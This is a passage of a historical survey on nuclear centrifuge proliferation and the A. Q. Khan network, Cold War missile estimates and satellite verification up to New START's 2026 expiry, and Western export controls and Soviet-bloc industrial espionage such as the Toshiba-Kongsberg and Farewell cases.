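The Dutch government investigated and tightened security, but Germany later made a similar mistake. Iraq began a secret centrifuge program in 1987 and at first made no progress. At least two experts from MAN Technologie, a German firm that worked with Urenco, then supplied blueprints and advice, and Iraq was testing a machine by January 1991. Urenco afterward sharply restricted what consultants and contractors could see. It supplies centrifuges to plants in the United States and France as a "black box", so that the operators cannot learn the classified details.

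### The network

In the late 1980s Khan began selling old Pakistani parts and designs. Iraq suspected a trap and turned him down. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987. It later acquired about 2,000 components, along with machine tools and special metals, many of them from Germany and Switzerland.

Libya tried to buy a complete program. In 1997 it received 20 assembled centrifuges and most of the parts for another 200, and it later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced type. Parts for the advanced centrifuges began arriving in December 2002. After American and British intelligence uncovered the program, Muammar Qaddafi agreed in December 2003 to give it up. Inspectors who came the next month found the centrifuge components and the equipment for a large machine shop still in boxes.

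Pakistan appears to have bartered centrifuge technology for missile technology with North Korea. Braun and Chyba (2004), in *Proliferation Rings*, cite officials who said North Korea had provided plans for a missile, which Pakistan tested as its own in April 1998. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending centrifuge blueprints and components in return that year. The deal suited both sides, since Pakistan was short of hard currency and North Korea's plutonium program was frozen.

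The exposure of the Iranian and Libyan programs revealed the network. At the end of 2003, after months of denials, Pakistan confirmed that Khan had passed on enrichment know-how, and in April 2004 it made parts of his confession public. By then the technology could no longer be taken back. In 2016 Acton wrote that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea were running enrichment plants with centrifuges derived from Urenco's. He also reported that the authorities had probably dismantled only part of the network.

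### Suppliers' clubs and their gaps

Exporters had been trying to coordinate since before Khan's theft. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to export specially designed nuclear equipment unless safeguards apply where it is going. In 1971 a group of exporters, the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a "trigger list" of the equipment this rule covers. After India's 1974 test, a second group formed, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has more than 40 members. Its rules go further:

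- It has a separate list of dual-use goods, such as certain pressure sensors that are useful in both enrichment plants and ordinary factories.
- Most buyers must protect what they buy against theft, as well as accept the full inspection from which India is exempt.
- Members promise restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology.

The group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, while Pakistan built its plant and Iraq and Iran sought centrifuge technology abroad. It became active again only after inspectors found that Iraq had bought centrifuge components from Western companies.

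Khan's network got around the rules by using middlemen and working through countries outside the group. It made many of its components in Malaysia and shipped goods through the United Arab Emirates, neither of which had meaningful export controls at the time. Tighter rules among the established exporters would have done little about this, so in 2004 the UN Security Council required every state to control such exports. But a 2008 survey of 38 states' reports found that only 16% to 42% of the states, depending on the subject, had any law on financing the trade, transporting the goods or sharing know-how with foreigners inside the country.

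The Nuclear Suppliers Group also has trouble governing itself. Its rules are not legally binding, and Acton says China broke them by agreeing to supply reactors to Pakistan. Decisions require consensus, and members needed more than seven years to agree on tighter rules for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. About 110 states can now manufacture something on the dual-use list.

### Could most countries do it alone?

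Better enforcement would not solve the problem if countries no longer needed to import anything important. Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that this is already the case. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and tools that were advanced then are now common. In his view, nearly all states could build centrifuges without foreign help or controlled materials and hide the plant.

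Kemp's main evidence is the history of centrifuge development in about 20 countries. According to a summary by Jenkins, a former British diplomat, 13 of the 20 countries that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help, and several others could have. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts the number at 14 and quotes Kemp as saying that these countries used minimal staff and technical resources. Australia's program, for example, started with two people and had no more than six researchers in its first three years. Kemp also cites once-secret American and British government studies. One of them may be the American report that Burr dates to about January 1967, which conceded that a country might make significant progress using only unclassified information.

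Kemp concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he recommends easing the security threats that drive some governments to seek nuclear weapons. For those that want prestige, he recommends strengthening the stigma attached to the weapons. He points out that countries such as Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. He thinks most such countries are satisfied with having the option and value their ties with the rest of the world more than an arsenal.

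Kemp's hopes for stigma rest on weaker evidence. He says only a few dictators built chemical weapons and other countries shunned them, but this overlooks the large American and Soviet stockpiles.

A more serious difficulty is that most of the countries that developed centrifuges alone did not cause alarm. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, a presentation on the illicit trade, argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on foreign purchases. This does not quite refute Kemp, since a government may buy parts simply because buying is faster. But Iraq's program floundered until the Germans arrived, which suggests that denying a program outside expertise can delay it by years.

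Iran took 19 years to go from its first blueprints to testing its first complete set of linked centrifuges, in April 2006. Union Carbide had estimated that a country with little industry would need eight years. Export controls do not explain the whole delay. Iran had suspended enrichment for about two years during negotiations, and the first parts from Khan's network were apparently of poor quality. Burr reports Kemp's view that Iran could have made better progress with the simpler Soviet design, so Khan's help may have slowed the program. Still, Acton judges that the tighter controls introduced after 1991 almost certainly slowed the secret programs discovered later.

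Kemp and Acton also give very different costs, partly because they are measuring different things. Kemp thought in 2014 that a small plant, enough for one bomb a year, might cost as little as $20 million. Acton's figure of a few hundred million dollars or more is for enrichment on a meaningful scale and includes developing the technology. A government starting from nothing would have to pay for both the development and the plant.

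Kemp accepts much of this, granting that controls force countries to develop the technology themselves and spend time solving problems, and that they limit how good the machines are. He also says that a state must know how to run a research program, and names Libya, and possibly Iraq, as countries held back by their own institutions. His case is therefore strongest for well-organized countries, many of which did not want a bomb. Controls delayed poorly organized countries that did want one. The delay mattered in Libya, because Qaddafi gave up the program before the equipment had been unpacked.

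That is a reason to work on motives while controls still cause delay. Braun and Chyba also want both, but they expect controls on the established exporters to matter less as developing countries trade with one another, build up their own manufacturing and depend less on those exporters.

### Laser enrichment and the case for looking ahead

All these measures came after the technology had begun to spread. Acton argues that governments should judge the risk before a company commercializes a new process, and he uses laser enrichment as his example.

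The United States spent 27 years and more than $2 billion on its own laser enrichment program before abandoning it in 1999. An Australian company, Silex Systems, had developed a different process, and General Electric bought the rights in 2006. Its joint venture with Hitachi applied in 2009 for a license to build a commercial plant. The venture advertised that a laser plant would be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant. Those same features could make a secret plant harder to find, and commercial success might encourage other countries to develop laser enrichment. The public stood to gain little, because enrichment typically makes up no more than 5% of the cost of nuclear electricity.

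Acton complains that no part of the government weighed the risk of proliferation before the license was granted. He does not claim that the United States should have refused it. If it had, Silex Systems might have taken the process to another country. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered only whether the company could protect classified information. It left wider proliferation questions to the executive branch, which ignored them. The company wrote its own assessment, which was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies. The commission granted the license in September 2012, and the following year it rejected a petition from the American Physical Society to require proliferation assessments in future. By early 2016 the venture had still not decided whether to build the plant.

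European radiation law requires governments to find that the benefits of a new practice outweigh the harm to health before they first approve it. Acton would apply the same test to proliferation, though he concedes that such judgments are difficult. In 1977 a British inquiry into a proposed reprocessing plant decided that the plant would help prevent proliferation, because foreign customers would not need plants of their own. Japan, the most important of those customers, built its own plant, as it had said it would.

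The American centrifuge studies of 1960 were the kind of assessment Acton wants, and they correctly predicted that many countries could build centrifuges and hide them. But by the time officials read the studies, Zippe had been working openly in Virginia for well over a year.

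## Missiles and satellites: how rivals came to accept being watched

The long-range missiles of the 1960s needed launch sites that a satellite could photograph, whereas a centrifuge plant can fit in an ordinary building. The United States and the Soviet Union designed their first limits on nuclear arsenals around what satellites could see. Earlier, Soviet secrecy had led American intelligence to estimate the Soviet missile force at many times its actual size.

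### Rockets and satellites with two uses

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. The first Soviet intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which Western analysts called the SS-6, launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, less than six weeks after Moscow announced a successful missile test. It worked better as a space launcher than as a weapon because its propellant could not stay in the tanks for long and every launch site needed a great deal of equipment. According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Site 43 for Soyuz rockets in Plesetsk*, the Soviet Union built only six pads for it, and in 1968 began converting two of them to launch satellites. Later versions still fly under the name Soyuz.

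The overlap between missiles and space launchers confused American analysts. In August 1959 the CIA asked a panel of experts whether many of the Soviet tests it had recorded as missile tests might be work on space launchers. According to a history in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, edited by Bird and Bird, the panel still expected the Soviets to deploy the SS-6 as a weapon, partly because the tests continued, but the Soviets deployed only a handful.

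Satellites also have both civilian and military uses. The United States passed off Corona, its first series of photographic spy satellites, as a research program called Discoverer. The first Soviet spy satellites, the Zenit series, shared their basic design with the capsule that carried Yuri Gagarin, the first person in space.

### The missile gap

For most of the 1950s Western intelligence had no agent with access to the Soviet missile program, and foreigners could not visit most of the country. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, took advantage of this to exaggerate. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had organized mass production of ICBMs, and in June a CIA paper treated the claim as fact.

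American forecasts had already jumped after Sputnik. In December 1957 intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint, gives slightly later dates and traces the number to an earlier Air Force forecast of about 500 long-range Soviet bombers. CIA economists worked out from tail numbers that the factory was making the bombers in batches of five, not ten. In Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts then dropped the bomber forecast and applied the same number to missiles.

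By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high:

| Middle of | Agencies' joint forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Air Force forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

Some analysts doubted that the Soviet missile program was as large as predicted. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the test range. Roland Inlow of the CIA calculated that a program of the predicted size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of such an effort. But U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the Air Force could reply that the missiles were somewhere else. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph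 two of the suspected sites.

That August, on the fourteenth attempt, a Corona satellite returned usable film. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's, but this mission covered more of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. Later missions showed that many suspected sites had no missiles and identified two real missile sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and Britain, reported in spring 1961 that the Soviet claim to a great missile force was a bluff.

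In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers. The Air Force dissented, insisting that the Soviets already had about 50. *National Intelligence Estimate* (1961), published by the State Department, records that the agencies had good coverage of just over half the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. Even the agencies' reduced estimate was too high, but their earlier forecast for 1961 had been 35 to 50 times too high. Their new forecast for mid-1963, 75 to 125 launchers, proved correct.

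### How the bluff backfired

The United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in missiles by 1961, and probably as early as 1959. Khrushchev's secrecy and boasting had hidden Soviet weakness but alarmed a richer rival. After Sputnik, the United States started or sped up about a dozen programs for long-range attack. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on a supposed Soviet lead, the "missile gap," and expanded the missile force as president. A mid-1960s article in The New Republic listed 800 Minuteman and 54 Titan missiles on land and 416 Polaris missiles for submarines, and put the American lead at three or four to one.

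In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, said that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. He still defended the decision to build it, because in 1961 nobody could be sure how many missiles the Soviets would build next. Corona's satellite photographs had disproved the missile gap, but they could not show what the Soviets planned to build, which explains why the American build-up continued.

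The estimates were too high partly because of Soviet secrecy and partly because some Americans benefited from high figures. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers of its own, usually gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Senator Stuart Symington, a leading critic of President Eisenhower's defense policy, got some of his information from an executive at Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. Without Soviet secrecy, though, these exaggerations would have been much easier to disprove.

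Exposing the bluff carried risks too. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, announced that the United States was well ahead of the Soviet Union. The Soviets had few ICBMs, but by the September estimate they had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Europe. In 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles of this kind to Cuba, where they could reach the United States. Many historians think he did this partly to make up for his shortage of ICBMs.

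### From Open Skies to tolerated satellites

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other photograph them from the air. Khrushchev dismissed the offer, known as Open Skies, as a spying scheme. He had a point, because the United States was a fairly open country and stood to learn much more than it revealed. The photographs could also have shown how weak Soviet forces were, an example of the transparency-security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

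Eisenhower began sending U-2s over the Soviet Union in 1956, violating its airspace. He suspended the flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and partly because he hoped for arms talks.

Satellites raised fewer legal difficulties. Sputnik had crossed dozens of countries without their permission, and no government had formally objected. The Soviet Union nevertheless proposed in 1962 that the United Nations prohibit using satellites to gather intelligence. The first successful Soviet spy satellite, a Zenit, returned its pictures the same year, and in 1963 Moscow dropped the demand. In 1964 Khrushchev told a visiting former senator, William Benton, that he could show President Johnson photographs of military bases taken from space.

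The Soviet Union now had its own satellites to protect and no reliable way to stop the American ones. It probably also found being watched easier to accept once it had a growing missile force, because the pictures would no longer show that it was bluffing.

### The 1972 agreements

President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only two sites for defense against long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for land-based and submarine-based missiles for five years. It let the Soviets keep more launchers, but the Americans had a lead in missile technology and more bombers, which the agreement did not cover.

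Under both agreements, each country would check the other with *national technical means*, its own satellites and other sensors, rather than with inspectors. The agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from deliberately concealing anything in a way that hindered verification, but did not require either side to change its existing construction practices. Neither text mentions satellites, and the American government did not officially admit to photographing other countries from orbit until 1978.

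Both sides complained under these rules. The Soviets objected to shelters that covered work on Minuteman silos, and the Americans eventually made the shelters smaller. The Americans objected when Soviet concealment increased in 1974, and by early 1975 it had stopped growing. The two governments raised such complaints privately in a joint commission.

Missile silos suited this kind of checking because they were large, slow to build and could not move. The Soviets had also replaced the SS-6 with missiles that could stand ready for long periods, so weapons and space launchers now looked different on the ground. One declassified American estimate, available from the online archive The Black Vault, put the Soviet force on 1 October 1972 at 1,527 ICBM launchers, 516 submarine missile launchers and 195 heavy bombers and tankers. Eleven years earlier, the agencies had not known whether the Soviets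 had four ICBM launchers or 200. The agreements revealed few new secrets because the satellites were already overhead.

Both sides had to be able to check compliance before they could make a deal, but they also had to want one. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that the Nixon administration wanted the ABM Treaty to reduce armaments, make a first strike less tempting, and give the United States an advantage over the Soviets. Limiting defenses fits the second aim, because a country that could shoot down a rival's surviving missiles would have less to fear from attacking first. Support from people with such different aims can help a treaty pass, but it does not mean that the rivals trusted each other.

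### Warheads and anti-satellite weapons

A photograph of a silo does not show how many warheads its missile carries. In 1970 the United States began deploying the Minuteman III, which could send three warheads to separate targets. That year it offered to ban such missiles, but only if the ban also covered testing and allowed on-site inspection. The Soviets rejected inspectors and proposed a ban on production and deployment that would still have allowed testing. They had not yet tested such a missile, so the American proposal would have kept them behind. The Americans could not have verified compliance with the Soviet proposal by satellite.

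The 1972 agreements therefore did not limit multiple warheads. Because they froze the number of launchers, adding warheads became the obvious way to expand, and the American stock of long-range warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's chief negotiator, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences.

Later negotiators found partial solutions. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which the Senate never approved, treated every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as if it carried them, because satellites and other sensors could observe the tests. Treaties in 1987 and 1991 brought in inspectors. In some later inspections, they counted the warheads on individual missiles, though the host could keep the warheads covered to hide their design.

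Anti-satellite weapons were even harder to limit. The 1972 agreements protected satellites used for verification from interference but did not ban weapons that could attack them. Since 1968 the Soviets had been testing satellites that approached and destroyed others, and the United States kept nuclear-armed rockets for the same purpose on a Pacific island until 1975. Talks in 1978 and 1979 ended without agreement. One obstacle was the American space shuttle, which was designed to retrieve satellites and which the Soviets regarded as a possible weapon.

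The difficulty has grown as more technologies have become able to disable satellites, including spacecraft that can refuel or repair them and interceptors built for missile defense. In February 2008 the US Navy used a modified interceptor to destroy a failing American satellite. China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile the year before, leaving more than 3,000 trackable pieces of debris, and Russia carried out a similar test in 2021.

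In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of missiles against satellites, and the UN General Assembly urged other countries to do the same. Russia and China voted against the resolution. Others could easily detect a violation because of the debris. But the promise limits only testing, so a country can honor the promise and still have the weapon.

### Sharing safety knowledge with a rival

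Each superpower also had an interest in the other's precautions against accidental or unauthorized launches, which could start a war that neither wanted. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting warheads with electronic locks so that no one could use the warheads without a code. American officials spoke publicly about the locks from 1962, partly because they hoped the Soviets would adopt something similar.

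The Americans could explain what their warhead locks did without revealing how to defeat them. A lock also makes a weapon safer without making it more destructive, so the Americans lost little if the Soviets copied the idea. The Soviet Union later fitted its own locks, but its leaders already had strong reasons to prevent unauthorized use of warheads, so the American example may have made little difference.

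Exchanges with China involved closer contact and proved more fragile. In the mid-1990s American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories began working together on ways to guard and account for nuclear material and to verify arms agreements. In 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. The following year a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox charged that China had stolen American warhead designs and used scientific contacts to collect secrets. The exchanges ended amid the scandal.

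The best-known criminal case, against the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, did not prove the charge. The laboratory fired him in March 1999, and prosecutors later brought 59 counts against him. In 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling secret information, and prosecutors dropped the rest. The concern behind the scandal still had some basis, because the people who knew most about protecting nuclear material often worked alongside weapon designers. The United States and China later resumed work on nuclear security, mainly through civilian agencies, and opened a joint training center in Beijing in 2016. But the United States lost much of its contact with the Chinese weapons laboratories, where safety mattered most.

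### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting long-range American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The United States went back to relying mainly on its own intelligence, and counting warheads became difficult again. In a compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, the United States could conclude only that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have slightly exceeded it.

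In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea. But the United States had not replied when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). That day Trump called instead for a new, modernized treaty (Arms Control Association, *The End of New START and What’s Next?*, 2026). Within a week Russia said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did (Wolf, 2026).

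Trump wants China to join a new nuclear arms treaty. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. This gap gives China less reason to accept limits. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

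In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (Arms Control Association, 2026), Daryl Kimball recommends that the nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces and pledge not to put more warheads on existing missiles. Satellites could check much of a freeze on missiles and bombers, but the pledge on warheads would be much harder to verify without inspectors.

Jane Vaynman's work with Coe explains why such deals are rare. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), she counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713 and argues that they become more likely when political upheaval in one country makes its rivals less sure what it will do. A government that is confident its rival would cheat won't sign a deal. If a new leader or public unrest in the rival country makes that government less certain, a deal may be worth the risk, provided that it includes intrusive monitoring. Upheaval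 can also lead countries that already trust each other to put an informal understanding in writing, with light monitoring, as a precaution.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles and allowed intrusive inspections, even though they distrusted each other. American officials had argued over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, while Mikhail Gorbachev's advisers had studied how far the Iran-Contra scandal and the 1986 congressional elections had weakened President Reagan. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably helped produce the treaty.

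Vaynman's theory explains why an opening might appear, but upheaval often happens without an agreement, so it cannot be enough by itself. Trump's party lost control of Congress in November 2026. That may make American policy harder to predict, which on Vaynman's argument would improve the chances of a closely monitored deal with Russia. Such unpredictability is less likely to persuade China, whose stated objection is that its arsenal is much smaller.

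## Western export controls and Soviet-bloc industrial espionage

While the superpowers negotiated over missiles, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced computers, machine tools and electronics out of the Soviet bloc. NATO did not expect to match the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, in troops or conventional weapons. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it decided in the early 1950s to rely on better technology, which meant controlling exports that had both commercial and military uses. The Soviet Union and its allies bought Western technology when they could and stole much of the rest.

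### How CoCom worked

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. By 1953 it had 15 members, including West Germany and Japan. It was not based on a treaty, and *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment, says the founders probably never wrote their agreement down. *Cocom Feuds Over Trade to East Bloc* (Kempe and Lachica, 1984) reports that the Paris phone directory did not list the committee and that its headquarters had no nameplate. Members kept CoCom secret because some European governments might have had to leave if forced to defend the embargo at home.

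CoCom kept three lists. One covered munitions and another covered nuclear goods, which the nuclear suppliers' groups later controlled as well. Members seldom argued about either. Most disputes concerned the third list, of industrial goods with possible military uses, which had three categories:

- **List I:** goods that members agreed not to sell to communist countries without the committee's permission.
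- **List II:** goods that members could sell up to a fixed quantity.
- **List III:** goods that members could sell freely, provided they watched how the buyer used them and reported the sale.

By one estimate, the embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War. It had shrunk to 118 items by July 1958, and in 1976 it had 149.

A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask its government to seek an exception. Delegates considered these requests every week, and any member could block one, though members rarely did. Of 1,087 requests in 1977, CoCom rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. Yet the United States also submitted nearly 40% of that year's requests, because its companies led the world in computers, which made up most of the value of approved exceptions. The total value of approved exceptions rose from $11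 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

The committee's decisions were not legally binding. A government could cite its national interest and go ahead with a sale the committee had refused, but this happened only about 12 times in 30 years. More often, governments avoided submitting awkward cases to the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### Quarrels between Washington and its allies

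At first Washington could use aid to pressure its allies. In 1949 it gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid. Under the Battle Act, countries that sold embargoed goods to the communist bloc risked losing American aid, but no president ever used the act.

In November 1962 the United States tried to stop its allies from selling large steel pipe for an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to Eastern Europe. It made the request through NATO because it knew Britain would refuse in CoCom. West Germany made its companies cancel contracts they had already signed, but Britain, Italy and Japan went on selling. The Soviet Union found other suppliers and expanded its own pipe industry, and the Office of Technology Assessment puts the delay to the pipeline at only a year. Many Europeans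 suspected that the United States was really protecting its oil companies from cheap Soviet oil.

Later disputes raised similar suspicions. In 1978 President Carter refused to let the American company Sperry-Univac sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. He reversed the decision the next year, but the contract went to a French company. Allies also resented American rules on re-export, under which a French buyer of American equipment needed Washington's permission to sell it on. Most other CoCom members refused to help enforce these rules. By the mid-1980s American companies and their affiliates accounted for about 90% of re-export applications by value, which suggests that many independent foreign companies ignored the requirement or did not know about it.

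Controls loosened during the détente of the 1970s. A CIA paper attributes this to the Soviet Union's growing ability to make the listed goods, the allies' wish to trade, and the spread of suppliers outside CoCom. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington persuaded the other CoCom members to stop granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In January 1982 CoCom held its first ministerial meeting in 25 years. It later added machine tools, chip-making equipment and software to its list, and settled a ten-year argument over computers by removing the less powerful models from the list.

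The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, part of a 1987 study, judged the revived CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Its weakest point was trade with Western countries outside CoCom, where a buyer could pass goods on to the Soviet bloc. Requiring unanimity made sense for adding items to the control list, since every member had to enforce it, but it also let a single government keep an outdated item on the list. The other members might then pretend to enforce a control they no longer believed in. The United States also caused friction with its allies by using trade restrictions to punish Soviet conduct as well as to deny military technology, most notably when it tried to obstruct a Siberian gas pipeline that the allies wanted.

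### The Toshiba-Kongsberg affair

CoCom also depended on exporters to describe their goods honestly. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts how two companies deceived their governments. Tekmashimport, a Soviet trading organization linked to the KGB, approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company. Wako Koeki brought in Toshiba Machine, in which Toshiba Corporation owned just over half the shares.

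The first deal, in April 1981, was for four milling machines costing $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high, could shape ship propellers up to 30 feet across, and controlled movement along nine axes at once. CoCom prohibited the sale of machines with three or more axes, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that these had two axes and were for a civilian plant. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrik, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls and told its government that they were for less advanced machinery. A second deal in 1983 added four five-axis machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million. Machines from both deals went to Leningrad, where the Soviets could use them to make smoother and therefore quieter submarine propellers.

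Two accounts describe how the sales came to light, and both may be true. In one, an employee of Wako Koeki tried to blackmail his colleagues and Toshiba Machine, then reported the sale to CoCom. In the other, the US Defense Department noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to its cause. Toshiba Corporation hired an American law firm to investigate. The firm's report described burned records and stifled whistleblowers, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. The lawyer in charge told The Christian Science Monitor that people at the highest level of Toshiba Machine had authorized the sales.

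Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which cost the company an estimated $100 million or more in sales. The Japanese government also barred C. Itoh, the trading house that had brokered the deal, from selling machine tools to those countries for three months. Toshiba Machine's president and two executives of its parent company resigned. A court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives. Norway shut down Kongsberg's trading company and charged its manager. In Washington, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with a sledgehammer in front of the press, and Congress considered banning Toshiba's products for two to five years (Los Angeles Times, 1987). An American government paper in the CIA's archive argued against mandatory sanctions of this kind because they would discourage other countries from helping to strengthen controls.

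It is much less clear how much the machines helped the Soviet navy. Some critics alleged that the machines had made Soviet submarines twenty times quieter, and estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that American officials had contradicted one another about whether the propellers became quieter before or after the sale.

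Toshiba claimed that the Soviets already had French equipment for making propellers. Toshiba had an obvious interest in saying so, but evidence from Norwegian police lends the claim some support. The Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* says the police reported that French, British, Italian and West German companies had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years. Some of the equipment ended up in plants that helped make submarine propellers. The Toshiba machines may well have improved Soviet propellers, but the Soviet Union had bought from so many suppliers that nobody can credit the whole improvement to one sale.

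### The KGB's technology service and the Farewell documents

The Soviet government centralized its acquisition of Western technology. In 1970 it set up Directorate T, a branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence service devoted to science and technology, whose operating arm was Line X. *Duping the Soviets* (Weiss, 1996) gives an insider's account of the American response. Gus Weiss worked on technology policy at the White House and later joined President Reagan's National Security Council staff.

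Détente gave Line X new opportunities. Soviet specialists began visiting American companies and laboratories in 1972, and about a third of one 100-member agricultural delegation were known or suspected intelligence officers. A visitor to Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. Leading figures in the Soviet computer industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company, then asked three days before arriving to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the trip, too late for the Defense Department to object. The request was legal and gave them access that no export license covered.

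American officials had only suspicions until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated stolen technology, began working for French intelligence under the code name Farewell. He photographed about 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and contained more than 100 leads on the agents they had recruited. President Mitterrand of France told Reagan about him that July.

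The documents also contained the KGB's requests and its record in meeting them. Weiss writes that Line X had fulfilled between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requirements. But the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, another part of the 1987 study, cites the same documents to show that the Soviets met only about one-third of their requirements each year. Both figures could be right if unmet requests carried over from one year to the next. In that case, Western controls often delayed Soviet acquisitions rather than preventing them. The assessment also reports that 70% of the targeted items the Soviets obtained were under export control, both in 1976–1980 and in 1981–1985, when controls were stricter. The Soviets paid at least twice the market price for dual-use technology they acquired illegally.

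Western governments used the names to expel or expose about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States answer the requests by supplying Line X with products that would seem genuine and later fail. He reasoned that the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything they had stolen. By his account, altered computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, faulty plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory, and "flawed turbines" went into a gas pipeline.

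That last detail is the basis for a claim in a 2004 memoir by Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the Air Force, that sabotaged software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian pipeline in 1982. A retired KGB officer who had served in the region denied it. Weiss mentions no explosion and no sabotaged software in the pipeline, so his account confirms at most that the United States supplied bad equipment. He also claims that the program had great success and was never detected, but the program was his idea, which is a reason to treat that claim with caution.

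Vetrov spied only briefly before he stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. Investigators then discovered his spying, and the Soviet authorities executed him in 1983. Weiss thinks the expulsions broke Soviet technology collection when the Soviet military most needed it. The expulsions seriously damaged Line X, but the Soviet bloc had other spies, and East Germany's deliveries of stolen technology were still increasing in 1988.

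### What East Germany gained from spying

More is known about East German industrial espionage because an index of the stolen material survived. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used it in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate how much spying between 1970 and 1989 helped the East German economy. They conclude that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

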